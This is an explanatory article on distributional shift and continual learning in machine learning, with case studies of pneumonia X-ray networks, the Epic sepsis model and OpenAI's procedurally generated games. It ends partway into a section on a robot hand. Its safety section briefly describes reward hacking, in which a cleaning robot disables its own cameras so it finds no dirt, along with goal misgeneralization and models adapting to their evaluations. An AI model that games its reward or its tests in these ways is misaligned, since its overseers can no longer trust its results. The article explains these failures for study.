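# Distributional shift and continual learning as problems in making AI learning safe

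## What distributional shift and continual learning are

Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings may have to handle traffic noise, or a spam filter may receive messages that spammers wrote to get past it. Models often fail under such conditions, and often with high confidence. Continual learning is learning from a changing stream of experience in a way that lastingly changes later behaviour. A model that keeps learning may adapt to distributional shift, but it can also lose abilities it had, and it drifts away from the version tested before release.

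### What a test score covers

Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by a long chain of arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the process of setting them. Developers collect examples, each an input $x$ with its right answer $y$, and choose a loss function $\ell$, which gives a number for how bad a prediction is. The training procedure then nudges the weights, over and over, to lower the average loss on the $n$ examples:

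$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for the $i$-th input. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Nobody wants it for its own sake. What developers want is a low *risk*, the average loss over every case the model could meet, and they cannot compute that because they never have every case. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes minimising the first quantity as a practical strategy, followed in the hope of roughly minimising the second.

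Testing a model on held-back examples supports the hope. If the developers choose the model before they look at the test set, its error there is an unbiased estimate of its true error. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so quadrupling the cases halves it. Learning theorists have also proved bounds on the gap between a model's training error and its true error, but the classical bounds are far too loose to explain why deep neural networks work as well as they do.

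All of this depends on the training cases, the test cases and later cases being drawn from the same source. That is, the training distribution (which situations occur in training, and how often) must match the deployment distribution (which situations occur in use, and how often). A test on ten million held-back cases is excellent evidence of how a system performs on the training distribution but, without a further assumption, no evidence of how it performs on any other.

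The further assumption is necessary. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay exactly the same but from tomorrow the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could tell from unlabelled pictures alone whether the swap had happened. The theory of distributional shift is therefore mostly about what stays fixed while something else changes.

### Three kinds of shift

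The probability of an input $x$ occurring with the right answer $y$ is $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often the input occurs and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely $y$ is to be the right answer given that input. It also equals $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. The standard categories of distributional shift are defined by which of these factors changes.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input feature). For example, a model might learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then have to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks unlike anything in the training set. The textbook also describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had plenty of samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples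 from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or alcohol consumption without detecting the disease. The startup's advisers thought standard corrections were unlikely to make the data usable.

*Label shift* is a change in how common each answer is, while each answer keeps producing the same kind of input. It fits cases where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, more people are ill, but the illness causes the same symptoms as before. Label shift is tractable because the new share of each answer can be estimated without knowing the answer for any new case. Suppose a screening model flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, and in a new town it flags 26% of everyone. If $p$ is the share of people in the town who are sick, then $0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.26$, so $p$ is 20%.

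*Concept drift*, or concept shift, is a change in the correct answer for a given input. For example, psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and the word for a soft drink differs between American regions. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts what students know, calls this perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, since the link between input and answer is what a model tries to estimate. The inputs may look the same as before, so unlabelled data may not reveal the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that any solution to concept shift must involve a later phase of learning, possibly with newly labelled examples. This is one way the study of shift leads into continual learning.

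The names are less settled than the definitions. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that researchers who work on data streams commonly call any change "concept drift".

### A worked example

A model might be good at one type of case, A, which made up most of its training data, and poor at another, B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in training | 90% | 10% |
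| Share of cases in use | 30% | 70% |
| Model's error rate | 5% | 40% |
| Importance weight | 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 | 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 |

On the training mix the model's error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. On the mix it meets in use, the error is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40% = 29.5%. The model has not changed, and it is no worse at either type than it was. Only the proportions moved, a pattern that *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) lists as sub-population shift. (Where the type is visible in the input, it is also a covariate shift.)

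The last row of the table shows the classic repair, importance weighting. Each old case counts in proportion to how much more, or less, common its kind has become:

$$\beta(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

These importance weights are unrelated to the weights inside the network. A test set of 1,000 cases from the old mix holds 900 of type A, with 45 errors, and 100 of type B, with 40 errors. Multiplying the A errors by 1/3 and the B errors by 7 gives 15 + 280 = 295 errors per thousand, or 29.5%, which is the correct error rate for the new conditions. Developers can also use the same weights in training. A mistake on a B case then counts 21 times as much as a mistake on an A case, so training puts more emphasis on the cases the model will see most often.

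In practice the ratio is unknown, so developers estimate it, often by training a second, simple model to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. The importance weight is close to 1 for inputs the second model cannot tell apart, and very large or very small for inputs it classifies easily. This method is attractive because it needs deployment inputs but not their correct answers, or labels, which are usually the expensive part.

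Reweighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the thousand cases above it is 1,000² / 5,000 = 200, a loss of four fifths, even though the shift is mild. If type B were instead one case in a thousand in training, and still 70% in use, its importance weight would be 700, and a thousand test cases would be worth about two. If type B never occurred in training, its weight would be infinite and the formula would fail, because there would be no type B cases to reweight.

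*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the usual guarantees for importance weighting require the average squared weight to be finite, and that real problems often violate this. In a simple example in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017), the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the training data cover a narrower part of the target population. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) finds that discarding input features can raise the effective sample size, which helps with a table of twenty columns but probably less with images or free text. Developers can also cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but somewhat biased. Importance weighting therefore works well when the mixture of familiar cases changes, but it helps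 little with inputs that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in training.

### Distributional shift as a safety problem

Statisticians had worked on these questions for years before anyone treated them as AI safety problems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) did much to bring them into AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design of a machine-learning system. They deliberately avoided scenarios about superintelligence and used a fictional office-cleaning robot as their example.

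"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. In the first category, the designers wrote down the wrong objective. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its reward depends only on dirt, or disable its own cameras so that it finds no dirt to clean. Disabling the cameras is an example of reward hacking, which is earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the second category, the designers can judge the robot's work properly, but only through checks that take too many resources to make often. In the third, the objective is fine but the learning process causes harm, because the data were too few or badly chosen, or the model was too crude. Distributional shift and safe exploration both belong to this third category.

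Safe exploration is a related problem for agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training that makes rewarded actions more likely. Such an agent must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot predict, or it will never improve on its current habits. The cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A bad experiment in a video game loses some points, while one with a robot helicopter can cause a crash. The simple exploration rules of the time picked actions at random or treated untried actions as promising, with no safeguard against disaster. Engineers added hard-coded overrides, such as a forced climb whenever the helicopter came too low. This works as long as they can list everything that might go wrong, which Amodei and colleagues doubted anyone could do for an agent running a power grid.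 The alternatives they reviewed included exploring in simulation, copying expert demonstrations, staying inside a region where every mistake is recoverable, and checking risky actions with a person.

Safe exploration and distributional shift both involve acting in situations the system doesn't understand. An exploring agent seeks out unfamiliar situations deliberately, whereas under distributional shift a system encounters them without seeking them, and it may give no sign that it has noticed. For example, a cleaning robot might use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked well on factory floors, or wash a pet with soap because it has never encountered one before. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is most concerned with such errors going undetected. A medical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence never triggers a human review, and a safety check that is itself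 a trained model, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, can fail in the same conditions as the system it guards.

From this Amodei and colleagues drew two demands. A model trained on one distribution and deployed on another should often perform well on the new one. It should also detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. The second demand is partly about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. It is in some ways the more modest, since a model can meet it while being useless at the new task, simply by reporting that it is useless. They described four families of approach:

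- Well-specified models: assume that the true relation between inputs and answers lies within the family of models under consideration, or at least that it stays fixed, and correct for the changed inputs, as importance weighting does.
- Partially specified models: assume much less, for instance only that errors average out to zero, or try to estimate a model's error rate on unlabelled new data without fixing its predictions.
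- Many training distributions: train on varied conditions in the hope that a model which copes with all of them will cope with the next.
- Cautious responses: once something looks unfamiliar, ask a human, gather more information or fall back on a safe policy.

The paper acknowledges the weak points. Covariate shift is an assumption that can't be tested without labels for the new data, so a method that relies on this assumption can fail silently, which it was meant to prevent. Training on many distributions doesn't guarantee that the next one will resemble them. Asking a human takes time that an agent in traffic may not have. The whole classification also assumes that a system trained with the right objective has acquired that objective. Later work at DeepMind on goal misgeneralization showed that this does not always hold. In a new setting, an agent can keep its skills but pursue a goal that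 matched the intended one only in training.

### Learning that does not stop

For simplicity, Amodei and colleagues considered one distribution in training and another in use, and left aside the case where data keep arriving and changing. Many real changes are ongoing, as when camera lenses wear, products come and go, or news accumulates. For such gradual drift, *Dive into Deep Learning* advises keeping the existing network and training it for a few more steps on the new data. This is fine-tuning, which means further training a model that has already been trained, using a smaller, more specific dataset. Repeating it indefinitely is the simplest form of continual learning.

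The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical formulation of continual learning, in which tasks arrive in sequence, each with its own data distribution. The model trains on the current task with only partial access, or none, to data from earlier tasks. The goal is to keep the total loss low across all tasks so far.

The usual failure in continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it is trained on something new. Researchers described it in 1989. It happens because tasks share weights. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) observes that tasks with separate weights would not interfere with each other, and that forgetting arises because a new task overwrites the capacity an old one was using. Training on the new task lowers that task's loss, which has no term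 for the old task.

The two-type example shows why this matters under shift. Suppose the developers fine-tune their model on B cases alone. Its error on B falls from 40% to 10%, but its error on A rises from 5% to 20%. On the current mix, total error falls from 29.5% to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. If the old mix then returns, as it might when winter returns for a shop's recommendation system, the error is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%, more than twice the original model's 8.5% on that mix.

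Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting still is in large language models. In her slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan calls it less of an issue now, because large models have spare capacity and developers can mix in old data or confine an update to a small set of added weights. But the survey by Hou and colleagues reports work in which forgetting during fine-tuning got worse as models grew from one to seven billion weights. It also reports a study in which models of 405 million and 10 billion weights absorbed new text with almost no loss when a little old text was mixed in. These results most likely mean that size alone does not prevent forgetting and that keeping some old data helps a great deal. Some of the measured loss may also be recoverable, since the survey cites evidence that part of it is a failure to apply knowledge the network still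 has. Other defences, such as elastic weight consolidation, limit changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which a network trained for a long time becomes less able to learn anything new. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrated this loss, sometimes severe, over thousands of image-recognition tasks. There was little evidence about language models until Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of eight sizes for *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* The models had from 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the vocabulary table. The researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion word fragments of each, for up to 48 rounds of all eight. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was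 not one of the eight languages, and measured how quickly it learned.

The two smallest models became worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first round. The model with 83 million weights did not get worse until after the seventh. Larger models at first got better at it, presumably because knowing eight languages helps with learning a ninth, and then got worse. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size, so the researchers think that size will postpone the problem without preventing it. They also found the decline when the mix of languages never changed, which suggests that it does not require abrupt switches of task. Commercial models are vastly larger, and it is unknown whether any of them has been trained long enough to reach this point.

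Preventing forgetting conflicts with preserving plasticity. A network keeps what it has learned if its weights are fixed, but it must change them to learn anything new, and changing them freely overwrites old knowledge. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) traces this stability–plasticity dilemma back to Stephen Grossberg in 1980. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can trivially look stable if it stops updating, replays all past experience, or keeps a separate model for every task. The first option prevents learning, and the other two need storage or computation that grows without limit. They also describe a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply during an update and later recovers. Testing only before and after the update would miss this drop, which is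 a problem if the system is in use at the time.

### Changing the weights or changing the notes

A language model can also change its behaviour while its weights stay put. Developers wrap the model in software that stores text between sessions (notes, past cases, instructions the system wrote for itself) and feeds relevant pieces back in with each new request. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, captures both routes in one formula:

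$$(\theta_{n+1},\,s_{n+1})=U_n(\theta_n,\,s_n,\,e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for whatever the system stores outside them, $e$ for new experience and $U$ for the update rule. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$, while an agent that keeps a notebook changes only $s$. Test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the inputs it receives while in use, counts as continual learning only if the changes persist.

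Most agents today adapt by storing notes as text rather than by changing their weights. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), constant weight updates are so costly and complex that developers deploy most agents as frozen models, whose weights don't change after release. All adaptation then has to come through the input. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) explains that stored text affects an answer only if the software retrieves it at the right moment. The advantage for safety is that a person can read and delete a stored note, which nobody can do with a small change spread over billions of weights.

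It is less clear how well the notebook route works. *Continual Learning Exam* sets 120 professional tasks, each with five levels in which later ones build on earlier ones, and tests 17 combinations of model and software with the weights frozen. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores reflect more than learning, though, because an agent also fails a level when the work is too hard for it, and after one failure it can't attempt the remaining levels.

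*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from Berkeley, compared eight methods of training one model with 8 billion weights on three unrelated subjects in a row (using software tools, answering financial questions, and biology). One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's standing instructions without changing its weights. With GEPA, the model's score on the financial questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back after the biology stage. Rewriting instructions can therefore cause forgetting too. The only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels did change the weights, but it used the model's own previous version as a teacher to keep its behaviour close to what it had been. The study also describes the opposite error, "catastrophic memorizing", in which a model fails to unlearn a fact that is no longer true.

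### When model, data and test all move

If a model is frozen, the world may change after release, but people still use the same model that developers tested. If only the mix of familiar cases has changed, developers can reweight their old test results to account for it. With continual learning, the model changes too, so reweighting those results is no longer enough. Developers measure the error of model $\theta_0$ on distribution $p_0$ before release, but at a later time $t$ users experience the error of $\theta_t$ on $p_t$.

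A model and the data it learns from also do not change independently. Meinert and colleagues stress that an agent's current behaviour determines which situations it encounters, and so what it can learn from next. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a well-known example in predictive policing. A model forecasts more crime in one neighbourhood, the police send more patrols there, the patrols record more crime, and the next version of the model trains on those records. Each update fits its data, but those data are partly a product of the previous update. Similarly, a model that serves one group of users badly may drive them away, and later training then gives that group even less weight.

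Continual learning also makes testing less reliable. Before release, developers put a static model through safety training, the late stage that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended, and then evaluate it. Chan argues that nobody can assume the results still hold once the model changes, and that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. If developers do run them continually and the scores feed back into learning, even implicitly, the model can adapt to the tests, which then stop measuring what they did before.

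For example, the model that the developers fine-tuned on type-B cases has a true error of 13% after the update, but its old test report gives 8.5%, or 29.5% when reweighted for the new mix of cases. To find the true error, someone has to label new cases and test the updated model on them, and the next update makes that result out of date.

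## Hospital prediction models that failed in other hospitals

Even a frozen model needs retesting when it is used in a new hospital. Developers usually build a medical prediction model from the records of a few hospitals and then offer it to many others, where the patients, machines and paperwork differ. Two closely studied examples are neural networks that check chest X-rays for pneumonia and a widely used warning system for sepsis.

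The usual measure for both is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Networks that could tell hospitals apart

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and held back a fifth of the patients for testing. They used the Indiana images only as an external test.

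| AUC when tested on: | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Trained on Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Trained on both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. Both networks also scored lower in Indiana, but these drops could have been due to chance because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 at those hospitals, which seemed excellent, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

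The 0.931 is odd because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH ones. It was higher on the pooled test because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. About 92% of the pneumonia images in that test therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets 0.92 × 0.80, or roughly 74%, of the comparisons right without looking at the lungs. Nearly all the remaining comparisons are between two images from the same hospital, and random guessing gets half of those right, for a total of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind.

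Bayes' rule gives the size of the temptation. If pneumonia looks the same in both hospitals, and $\pi_h$ is the share of images with pneumonia at hospital $h$, then

$$\text{odds of pneumonia}=\frac{\pi_h}{1-\pi_h}\times\frac{P(\text{image of lungs}\mid\text{pneumonia})}{P(\text{image of lungs}\mid\text{no pneumonia})}$$

The first factor is about 43 times larger for Mount Sinai than for NIH. Coming from Mount Sinai rather than NIH therefore raises the odds of pneumonia as much as a lung finding that is 43 times more common with pneumonia than without it. A network that minimises its average loss on the pooled data should use the hospital to predict pneumonia if it can identify it.

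Zech and colleagues trained a neural network only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place on a patient to show left or right. Covering the marker would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scanner settings, image processing and file compression may all leave traces that differ between hospitals.

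This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not what its developers wanted it to detect. It recurred during the pandemic. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 were accurate on images from the sources they had trained on but performed poorly on images from other sources.

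### Why held-out images hide the shortcut

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

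A developer who used the held-out test to choose between these two networks would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana. The held-out images carry the same traces of their hospital as the training images, with the same link to pneumonia, so the shortcut works as well on them as it did in training. Testing on held-out data detects overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples, but it doesn't detect a shortcut that works on both sets of images.

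### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

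In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, meaning a test on patients from outside the sites where it was developed. The test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. An alerted patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight such patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

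The model also did poorly at hospitals other than Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. The AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm (many small decision trees added together) and a different definition of sepsis, called Sepsis-3, which requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records.

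### Patients, equipment, records and treatment

A model's results can change simply because hospitals treat different patients. Suppose a sepsis model catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 12% of everyone else. About a quarter of its alerts are right in a hospital where 6.4% of patients develop sepsis, but only 8% are right in one where 1.8% do. Some patients are also harder to rank by risk. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system, with the scores hidden from staff. The AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is very ill.

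Differences in equipment can affect a model even within one hospital. Mount Sinai used portable scanners from one manufacturer on its wards and from another in its emergency department, and stored the emergency images with the colours inverted. A network could tell the two departments apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the scanner could serve as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, just as the hospital did.

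Differences in how hospitals keep records are a form of concept drift, because they change what counts as the right answer. The Mount Sinai labels marked pneumonia as present if the radiologist had raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same patients and the same model scores, and the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

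Treatment is the most awkward cause, because doctors often suspect sepsis and act before a patient meets the formal criteria, and the original Epic model took antibiotic orders as an input. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.87 for all predictions up to discharge, but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the analysis also excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics. Part of the fall may be due to thinner records that early in a stay. Still, an alert is of little use to doctors who are already treating the patient.

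Alerts can change the outcome too. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the records show a false alarm. If it leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders count towards the Sepsis-3 definition and can make the alert look correct.

### What hospitals and developers have tried

Training on data from several hospitals is an obvious remedy, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. The original Epic model was developed with data from three health systems and still failed elsewhere. The pneumonia network trained on two hospitals had the best Indiana score, though with 39 cases that could be luck. Equalising the pneumonia rates closed the gap between the held-out and Indiana scores, but developers can only equalise differences they know about. Zech and colleagues learned of the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand.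 Importance weighting can adjust for a new mix of patients, but not for a scanner that never appeared in training.

Local recalibration is a cheaper option. A hospital compares the model's predicted risk $p$ with what happened to its own past patients, and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to get a corrected risk $p'$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Recalibration can correct probabilities that are badly off, as they were for the pneumonia networks. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted and actual risks rise together, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images. But as long as $b$ is positive, recalibration leaves patients in the same order, so it does not change the AUC and cannot fix a model that ranks patients by the wrong features.

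Local fine-tuning changes the model itself, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 local encounters for it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the revised model through 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites, and the revised model did better at every site. The hospitals still could not share an alert threshold, because the one that caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at one system and 37 at another.

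It is unclear how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model without any local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston and got 0.86, well within the range of the tuned versions. None of these studies ran tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, so the new algorithm and the new definition of sepsis may account for most of the improvement.

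These AUCs also overstate the model's performance in practice, because they use each patient's highest score, whereas staff see a stream of predictions. When Tuttle and colleagues judged predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce the number staff receive, lowered it to 0.53, perhaps because early false alerts muted later, useful ones. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

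Monitoring for drift means measuring performance repeatedly over time. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC each week and detected no decline, but their data covered less than six months. Performance can decline over longer periods. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 X-ray model that scored 0.76 on images from its own institution and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year later. The two periods overlapped, so time may not be the only reason for the drop.

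Monitoring is harder once staff act on the alerts. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis, the model flags 60, and prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of those. The records then show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its measured hit rate has fallen from 60% to 50% because its alerts helped prevent cases, and retraining it on those records would teach it that those 20 successful warnings were mistakes. Wong and colleagues note that this problem has no standard solution. Hospitals can at least run a model silently before showing its alerts to staff, as Patel and colleagues advise. Retraining also produces a model that regulators have not reviewed, which raises the question of how to approve a medical device that keeps changing.

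### How much of this is distributional shift?

Distributional shift may be too broad an explanation for these failures. Any drop in a model's performance between two hospitals can be called distributional shift, even if the cause is a fault that already existed at the training hospital but that nobody had looked for.

The pneumonia study partly bears this out. Its most striking drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, was mostly not caused by the move to Indiana, because the network's scores within its two training hospitals were already 0.805 and 0.733. Scoring each hospital separately would have revealed this. The networks trained at a single hospital did perform worse at other hospitals, which is clearest when they are compared on the same images. On Mount Sinai's images, the network trained there scored 0.802 and the NIH network 0.695. On NIH's images the gap was much smaller, with the NIH network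 scoring 0.750 and the Mount Sinai network 0.717.

Some shortcuts would also work in other hospitals, so testing there might not expose them. Zech and colleagues raise this risk for collapsed lungs. NIH images of patients with the condition often show the chest tube that treats it. A network that detected the tubes might do well at every hospital with the same practice, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

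The objection is stronger for the Epic model. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap to the development data, which identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Two results support this explanation. The original model reached 0.87 at Michigan when later predictions counted, and Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study that used diagnosis codes and found 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Much of the fall to 0.63 therefore probably came from testing the model on a harder task, which Epic could have done in its own development hospitals. Shift, including differences in how hard patients are to rank, better explains the spread from 0.54 to 0.72 among nine hospitals in a single study.

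The results for the revised model fit this reading. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors first acted, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also found little or no drop in AUC in most such comparisons. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, however, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which is often an early sign that doctors suspect sepsis.

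Retraining on local data can correct for differences in patients and machines, but if the outcome is poorly defined, retraining reproduces the fault in every hospital. Sepsis-3 may have this fault by setting the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres reviewed eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time.

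## OpenAI: training in varied simulated worlds and testing on real conversations

Training on only two or three hospitals did not guarantee that a model would work at the next one. OpenAI tried varying the training conditions much more widely, so that real use would look like one more variation. It had treated distributional shift as a safety problem from early on. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), its announcement of the paper by Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI asked whether a system could cope with changes in its data "or at least fail gracefully". A few months later, Amodei (2017) listed shift among five problems in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, a talk about a platform on which agents learned to use games and other software.

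### CoinRun and Procgen

At that time researchers usually tested a game-playing agent on the same levels it had trained on, so an agent could score well just by memorising a route. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), to distinguish memorisation from skill that carries over to new levels. The agent starts at the left of a platform game and must get past pits, saws and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which is its only source of reward. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many levels as they like and keep some back for testing.

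Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of those, but only about two thirds of new ones. The share of new levels solved rose with the number of training levels, reaching nearly nine tenths at 16,000. Even then, the agents did slightly better on levels they had seen. An agent that trained on a new level every time, about two million in all, did best.

Procgen (2019) extended the experiment to 16 games, each with its own level generator. Agents typically had to train on 500 to 1,000 levels before they generalised at all, and in some games on about 10,000 before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

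These tests are limited, however, because the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. The training and test distributions were therefore identical, and a small training set was a poor sample of them. CoinRun measured whether an agent had learned the generator's whole range, a prerequisite for testing how it handles anything outside that range. The coin, for instance, was always at the far right, and when later researchers moved it, skilled agents often ran past it.

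### A robot hand trained in simulation

A robot trained in a simulator faces distributional shift when it moves to the physical world, because no simulator gets friction, wear or the springiness of a rubber fingertip exactly right. In domain randomization, engineers train the robot in many simulators, each inaccurate in a different way, and hope that reality falls somewhere among them. They have to choose how much to vary each property. If the ranges are too narrow, they may not include the real values, and if they are too wide from the start, the robot may learn nothing.

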